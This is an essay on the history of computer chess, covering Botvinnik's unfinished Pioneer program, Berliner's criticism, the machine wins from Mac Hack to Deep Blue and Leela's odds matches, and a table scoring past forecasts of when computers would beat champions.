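Friedel (2020) describes visiting Botvinnik's team in Moscow in 1982 with Ken Thompson, co-creator of the champion program Belle. The team could not show them a computer or a program, but explained how their program had found the bishop sacrifice with which Botvinnik beat José Raúl Capablanca in 1938. Thompson then set up a position from a 1913 game in which Alexander Alekhine had sacrificed his queen to force mate. Friedel quietly removed a white pawn, which made the sacrifice a losing move. Botvinnik noticed at once and stopped smiling. His programmers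 worked through their algorithm with pencil and paper and announced that the program would "definitely" find the sacrifice in under two minutes.

This was a prank, and the programmers were working by hand, but it suggests they could fit the algorithm's reasoning to a move they already believed was right. Friedel suspected that if they had a program at all, they were mostly tuning it to find the Capablanca sacrifice.

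In 1983 the International Computer Chess Association's *ICCA Journal* published Botvinnik's article "The Game of Chess: Its past, present and future". Berliner cited no dated promise from it when he attacked Botvinnik's record. A year later, in the preface to *Computers in Chess*, Botvinnik admitted that Pioneer had made no substantial advances and that the chess program was still incomplete after ten years. The publisher nevertheless described Pioneer on the back cover as a master-level program, which Berliner found particularly offensive.

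### Why Pioneer never played

Nobody ever published a complete game by Pioneer. In his preface, Botvinnik blames the difficulty of the problem, his mathematicians' disenchantment and, above all, the shortage of computer time.

Botvinnik described the state of the program in an *ICCA Journal* interview in the late 1980s. Vardi, d'Arcy and Collier discuss the interview in a newsgroup thread that reproduces long extracts. He said the program was "completely ready on the conceptual level", but mathematicians who didn't play chess had written it, and its 60,000 lines of Fortran were full of mistakes. It could not yet play games, but he said that, bugs aside, it already built a tree "like a master". The team had sixteen hours a week on a weak machine, on Sundays and at night, and a single tree took six or seven hours, so they could build about two a week. Two of his four mathematicians had left,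 and he expected to lose the others if they did not get their own computer. He did not forecast when the program would be finished.

These were real handicaps, since at two trees a week anyone would take years to debug a program of that size. But in the draft Hudson posted, Berliner writes that Botvinnik turned down an offer, made before the 1989 world championship in Edmonton, of a machine of the type he had been using but a hundred times faster, with expenses paid for himself and an assistant to come two weeks early.

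On such a machine, a tree that had taken six and a half hours would have taken about four minutes, close to the three minutes a move that programs had in tournaments. Two weeks of eight-hour days would have produced about 1,700 trees, which would have taken more than thirteen years at the Moscow rate. Berliner gives no reason for the refusal, and his is the only account of the offer. Botvinnik was in his late seventies and had just lost half his programmers, so he may have doubted that one assistant could get the program to play at all. Still, the refusal makes it hard to believe that computer time was the main obstacle.

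Botvinnik's two remaining programmers, Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), soon tested Pioneer on a computer with Intel's 80386 processor, then used in fast personal computers. They reported that it was too slow for tournaments but chose moves and followed lines as a highly rated player would. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, they add that a search could take several hours and that the program failed in some positions, "especially in endgames". This was awkward because Botvinnik had used endgame studies to showcase the program. They also said that Pioneer found the strongest move in most cases, but these were selected positions and it had hours to search. The Pioneer project ended in 1990, the same year that Donskoy's new Kaissa was playing tournament games on a personal computer.

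Michael Collier argued in the thread with Vardi and colleagues that a slow program can still be right in principle. He thought it premature to dismiss Botvinnik's approach because nobody had tried it on a supercomputer or special chess hardware.

But more speed would not have fixed the errors that Michael Brudno describes in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*. A co-worker of Botvinnik's recalled that the algorithm would attack a weakness in the enemy position while missing a mate in two. When the programmers added a special case for that, it missed an undefended piece, and after they fixed that, something else went wrong. Botvinnik was used to teaching very strong players, who do not need to be told about a mate in two, so a program built from his explanations lacked the basics he had never had to explain.

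The method did have some success outside chess competitions. Botvinnik's institute worked on electric power, and his group adapted the approach to plan the monthly repair of power stations in central Russia. They finished this program, Pioneer-2, in a few months, and in October 1980 it produced a plan in 40 seconds. Botvinnik took this as validation of the method. The program was useful, but it was easy to improve on plans that technicians had drawn up without computers, and repair scheduling involves no opponent trying to exploit mistakes. In chess, David Kittinger used a refined version of Botvinnik's move-generation tables in the Novag Constellation, a commercial chess computer of the early 1980s, but did not adopt his theory of how masters think.

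### CC Sapiens and Berliner's criticism

Botvinnik continued into his eighties with a new program, CC Sapiens, and three new collaborators. In June 1993 he published "Three Positions" in the *ICCA Journal*, disputing the doubts of Richard Greenblatt, who wrote Mac Hack, that a program modelled on a master's thought could succeed. His first example came from a 1989 game between Kasparov and Zoltán Ribli. He presented a line as giving White at least a draw, and admired how closely the analysis resembled a master's. In the line's final position, however, Black has a queen check that wins a rook. The editors added a footnote blaming an error in the subroutine for fork trajectories.

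This provoked Berliner's article, "Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style". Berliner had worked on selective programs for over twenty years and was not a partisan of full-width search. In the draft that Hudson posted, he calls Botvinnik's 1970 book "magnificent". He writes that its formulas for things strong players see at a glance were exact and programmable, and that they considerably influenced several of his own programs. He objected to everything Botvinnik had done since. The 1970 book had set 60 problems for a future program, and by Berliner's count the 1984 book solved one of them. Botvinnik had also never entered a program in a tournament. Berliner admitted that he resented the fact that people who funded research believed Botvinnik.

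Berliner's technical criticism, which is more important than his insults, was that Botvinnik relied on planning and neglected the control of search. No plan can anticipate everything that might go wrong with it, so a program needs search to find the flaws. In another of the three positions, the program stopped at a point where White was a pawn ahead but losing. Berliner estimated that recognising this without searching would take 20 pages of code, while searching some 20 more positions would probably have settled it. Chess has thousands of such situations. If he was right, copying a master's judgement takes more work the further a programmer goes, and the alternative to each extra piece of knowledge is to search a few more positions, which takes less time every year.

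The Kasparov–Ribli position supports him. Berliner's selective program found a win for White in about two minutes, though he later had to fix a bug before it found every line. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building chess machines at IBM, replied to Hudson's post that his Deep Thought II had found the entire solution within the three minutes of a tournament move. The longest line in the solution runs to 31 ply. Botvinnik had justified narrow trees by arguing that a wide search has to be shallow, but Deep Thought II searched millions of positions and still went deeper here than his program did.

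Bronstein also criticised "Three Positions", in a reply titled "Mimicking Human Oversight". In 1994 Botvinnik and his collaborators published "Solving Shannon's Problem: Ways and Means". When he died in May 1995, neither Pioneer nor CC Sapiens had played a complete game in public.

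## When machines beat masters and champions, and how the forecasts fared

When Botvinnik died in 1995, machines had beaten masters in single games, won a match against a grandmaster and earned a grandmaster's rating, but they had not beaten the world champion in a match. Deep Blue did that two years later, using the kind of wide search that Botvinnik had spent some thirty years trying to avoid.

### From the first tournament win to Kramnik

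In 1967 Mac Hack became the first computer program to beat a human in a tournament game. Its opponent was rated 1510, and Bobby Fischer called the loser's play "a disgrace to the human race" in a magazine column that Winter reprints. In July 1976 Chess 4.5 won all five of its games at a tournament in California, but it played in a section for players rated 1600 to 1799.

Strong players first lost to machines at blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the game. Winter cites a list of six players who lost blitz games to Chess 4.6 in 1977, including Hans Berliner and the grandmasters Robert Hübner and Michael Stean. Friedel (2019), in *1978*, translates a July 1978 German magazine article in which Wolfram Runkel reports that Stean exclaimed during his game, "This computer is a genius!" Blitz makes a machine look stronger than it is, because a human in a hurry overlooks the short tactical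 tricks that a full-width search always finds.

Computers took longer to beat masters at normal speed. In 1981 Cray Blitz, running on a supercomputer, beat a player rated 2262 while scoring 5–0 in the Mississippi State Championship. Belle earned a United States master rating in 1983, and its designers, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, collected $5,000 from a prize fund set up by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin.

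Computers first beat grandmasters in 1988. In September, Berliner's machine HiTech beat Arnold Denker 3½–½, though Denker's rating was only 2300 by then. Deep Thought's win over Bent Larsen two months later was more impressive because it came in a tournament where the machine shared first place, ahead of the former world champion Mikhail Tal. In August 1989, Deep Thought's builders won $10,000 from the Fredkin fund because the machine had reached an American rating of 2500. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 that October.

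Kasparov lost a rapid game to the program Chess Genius in 1994. In February 1996 he lost a game at normal speed to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. An improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½ in a rematch in May 1997. The score was level before the last game, so the rematch alone is weak evidence that the machine was stronger.

Regan rates the moves by comparing them with the choices of a strong later program. For the 1997 match, he puts Deep Blue at 2850, plus or minus 190 points, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260. The ranges overlap, and Kasparov's figure is far below his official rating, so he may simply have played badly that week.

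The next few matches were close. Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. Then Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5½–½ in 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz that November is the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2, partly because Kramnik overlooked checkmate in one move in one game. Machines first beat a champion in a match in 1997, but they were not clearly better than the best humans until about 2005.

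### The gap in 2026

In a ChessBase retrospective on fifty years of computer tournaments, Jonathan Schaeffer writes that program ratings rose from roughly 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000. The highest human rating Regan records is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, so the 4000 mostly measures programs against each other. If the two ratings were comparable, Carlsen would be expected to score one or two points in a thousand games.

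Games in which the program starts without one of its pieces give a more direct comparison. As recently as 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. That changed with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the ideas behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. The Spectator describes a version tuned to play without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this version won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move.

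Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds. He also lost 9½–4½ at rook odds and drew a match at queen odds, played at an even faster speed. By the Elo formula, the 14–2 score corresponds to a lead of about 340 points for Leela, even with the knight handicap.

These were fast games, and humans do better with more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports a 14-game knight-odds match against a player named Liang, who lost six games and drew four in the fastest section, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Joel Benjamin then played eight games at classical speed. Blass (2025) quotes the score before the last game as 4–3 to Benjamin, so he could no longer lose the match (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

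In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played the chess program Leela at classical speed, mostly with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master a win. By March 2026 the project was offering blitz games in which Leela started without two knights, or without its queen against an opponent missing a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player rated over 2500 at blitz to win more games than they lose over 30 games at queen-for-knight odds.

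### Levy's bet

The most famous forecast in computer chess was a bet about beating David Levy. In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. The host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

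*Man versus Chess Machine* (Vishaal, 2010) reprints a speech in which Levy retold the story. The £500 was more than six months of his salary, and the total reached £1,250 after other researchers joined in.

Later accounts often misstate the terms of Levy's bet. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* says the researchers had predicted that a computer would beat the world champion, while Regan names Allen Newell as Levy's opponent. The first mistake matters for judging the forecast because Levy was much weaker than the champion. Runkel gives Levy's rating as 2325, about 460 points below Fischer's peak, and after beating Levy, machines took another eight years to beat the champion.

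Two former world champions took opposite sides on Levy's bet. Max Euwe wanted a share of it as soon as he heard about it, but Levy refused. Botvinnik told Levy, "I feel very sorry for your money, David." Levy doesn't say when this was, but the remark fits Botvinnik's outlook at the time. In July 1968, Botvinnik had told an audience in the city of Vladimir that a machine's success at chess might be almost as important as the discovery of fire, again without naming a year.

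Levy saw no point in a formal challenge match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He beat Kaissa that year, and in August and September 1978 he beat Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½–1½. He told Runkel that his plan was to avoid tactics, build a safe position and wait for the program to weaken itself with aimless pawn moves. He said he could even move a defender away from his king, because the program would not treat this as a reason to attack.

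In 1979 Levy bet another $1,000 that no program would beat him in the next five years, and he won again, beating Cray Blitz 4–0 in April 1984. He and the magazine *Omni* then offered $5,000 to the first program to beat him, with no deadline. Deep Thought did it in December 1989, winning all four games. McCarthy's forecast was about 11 years too early, as was Botvinnik's if he meant his sympathy for Levy literally.

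### Other forecasts from 1957 on

The American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had made a much bolder forecast. In a 1957 talk, published the next year, they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing.

Levy's forecasts followed the latest results quite closely, and the slow progress of the following years made him pessimistic. In 1973 he wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, that a program was unlikely to become an international master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By July 1978 he had lost two fast games to Chess 4.6, and he told Runkel that a computer might beat the world champion in ten years.

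In 1984 an American computing conference asked a panel when a computer would be "the unassailed expert on chess". Monty Newborn said in five years. Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt, who had both written strong programs, said about the end of the century. Thompson said it was bound to happen eventually, and Tony Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

Soviet players were just as divided. A translator's note to Bronstein and Smolian (1978), in *Chess of the Third Millennium*, quotes their account of a 1975 newspaper survey that asked six former world champions whether anyone would ever create an electronic grandmaster. Botvinnik said yes and Smyslov said no. Euwe avoided a direct answer, Spassky declined to give one, Petrosian was sceptical, and Tal hoped nobody would, because he thought the public would lose interest in a game without mistakes.

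Bronstein and Georgy Smolian thought that only machines could become unbeatable, since the number of reasonable positions is huge but limited. They imagined grandmasters using portable computers during their games. They saw the machine mainly as an assistant and did not say in what year it would overtake the champion.

In a 1989 interview that Winter translates, Kasparov said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He argued that no program would surpass human intelligence, including intuition and imagination, and asked whether a machine could write a novel or conduct the interview. Smyslov had made a similar argument about music.

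In the same year, Botvinnik predicted a 6–6 tie between twelve programs and twelve Dutch masters, who were to play in Hilversum in April 1989. The masters won 8½–3½. Deep Thought was missing because its builders were modifying it, but on one board it could have added at most a point to the programs' score.

### Scoring the forecasts

In the table, "too early" means that the date in the forecast came before the event.

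| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world champion within ten years | 1967 | Champion lost a match in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Averbakh | 1963 | A machine will compete with masters and even grandmasters "in about 35 years' time" | About 1998 | Master rating 1983, grandmasters beaten 1988 | 10–15 years too late |
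| Bronstein | 1963 | Separate championships for men and machines | 2000 | Machine championship from 1974 | Right |
| Smyslov | 1963 | A machine cannot play better than a man | None | 1997 | Wrong |
| Horowitz and Rothenberg | 1963 | Humans will keep the title for centuries without a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain" | None | 1997 | Depends on the exception |
| Fischer | 1968 | A computer can eventually become champion | None | 1997 | Right, undated |
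| McCarthy | 1968 | A program will be able to beat Levy within ten years | 1978 | December 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Botvinnik | After the 1968 bet | Sorry for Levy's money | 1978, implied by the bet | December 1989 | 11 years too early, if literal |
| Levy | 1973 | No program of international master standard before 2000 | 2000 | HiTech passed 2400 in 1988 | 12 years too late |
| Botvinnik | 1973 | A small computer will appear as a "chess player" in one or two years | 1974–75 | Depends on the meaning | See below |
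| Botvinnik | 1975 | There will be an electronic grandmaster | None | Grandmaster-level rating 1989 | Right, undated |
| Levy | 1978 | A computer could possibly beat the champion in ten years | 1988 | 1997 | 9 years too early |
| Newborn | 1984 | Unassailed expert in five years | 1989 | 1997, or about 2005 | 8–16 years too early |
| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | The same, about the end of the century | About 2000 | 1997, or about 2005 | 3 years too late to 5 too early |
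| Botvinnik | 1989 | Programs will tie 6–6 with Dutch masters | April 1989 | 3½–8½ | 2½ points too high |
| Kasparov | 1989 | No machine will ever beat him | None | 1997 | Wrong after 8 years |

How accurate Botvinnik's 1973 remark was depends on how strong his small machine had to be. If it only had to play a complete game, one had already done so in 1970, when a minicomputer took part in the first American computer championship. If he meant a machine an ordinary buyer could own, the forecast was about three years too early. Runkel found two on sale in West Germany in 1978, for 600 to 800 marks, and mated one of them in nine moves. If the machine had to play at master strength, the forecast was up to 16 years too early, since shops were selling such machines by 1990. If "chess player" meant grandmaster, a good candidate is a mobile phone that won a tournament in Buenos Aires in 2009 with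 a performance rating of 2898, some 34 years after his deadline.

Averbakh's date of 1998 for computers competing with grandmasters was at least a decade too late, though it would have been an excellent forecast of when they would beat the world champion.

People remember forecasts like these because the forecaster made a bet, was famous or was badly wrong. A programmer who guessed 1997 in a private letter would not be in the table. The entries also aren't independent. Four are by Levy or about his bet, and Levy's recollection is the only source for Botvinnik's remark that he felt sorry for Levy's money. The sample is therefore much too small to show whether Soviet forecasters were better than American ones.

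### Why the timing was hard

Most forecasters who thought a machine would win had no method for estimating when. One method is to calculate how quickly full-width search gets deeper. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a program can search one ply deeper about every 6.5 years, or every 3¼ years with ideal alpha-beta pruning.

The calculation also depends on how much strength each ply adds. Regan reports that Thompson played versions of Belle against each other at different depths and found a steady gain of about 200 Elo points a ply. In a later experiment with Condon, the gain shrank beyond seven ply. The table starts from Michael Brudno's estimate of 1650 for the best programs in about 1974 and shows when they would reach 2850, roughly Kasparov's peak.

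| Gain per ply | No pruning | Ideal alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 2013 | 1993 |
| 100 points | 2052 | 2013 |

The actual date, 1997, is near the most optimistic of these dates. But a forecaster in 1974 did not have Thompson's figures, and could have reached any date within a span of nearly sixty years from reasonable assumptions.

The hardware did not follow the 18-month schedule either. Chess 4.5 examined fewer than 1,500 positions a second in 1977, and Deep Blue examined 200 million in 1997. Speed doubled about 17 times in those 20 years, or once every 14 months, partly because IBM built special chess chips. Better software also produced sudden jumps. In Schaeffer's article, Newborn credits iterative deepening with taking programs from the level of a good club player almost to master in a year or two. This technique searches to one ply, then two, then three, and uses each result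 to decide which moves to try first in the next search, so alpha-beta can skip more moves.

Regan compares two projections from 1990 that show even the builders of the best machines disagreed. Berliner and his colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the Deep Thought team projected a rating of 3400 from a basic search of 14 or 15 ply with much deeper extensions. Deep Blue ended up between the two. Regan finds that early estimates of how strong programs already were had been basically right, but forecasters misjudged how fast programs would improve.

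### Which method won

Botvinnik correctly predicted that machines would win, but he thought programmers would have to write down how a master thinks. Deep Blue won without this. Like Kaissa, it searched widely and followed forcing lines further than others. Smyslov and Kasparov were right that programmers could not easily reproduce a master's imagination, but they wrongly thought this would protect the champion.

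Since then, programs have moved back towards narrow trees. Regan credits much of the gain from software to searching less promising moves to a smaller depth and to the null move, which Kaissa's programmers were using in the 1970s. Together, these techniques reduce the effective number of moves per position to below two, about as few as de Groot found that grandmasters consider. The phone that won in Buenos Aires examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Regan also cites an experiment in which a recent program on a smartphone trounced a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

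That lends some support to Botvinnik's belief in small trees, but programmers did not use his methods. They tested each shortcut in huge numbers of games and kept those that made the program win more often. Leela's neural network learned to judge positions and choose promising moves by training on games the program played against itself, so it did not need a master's explanations.
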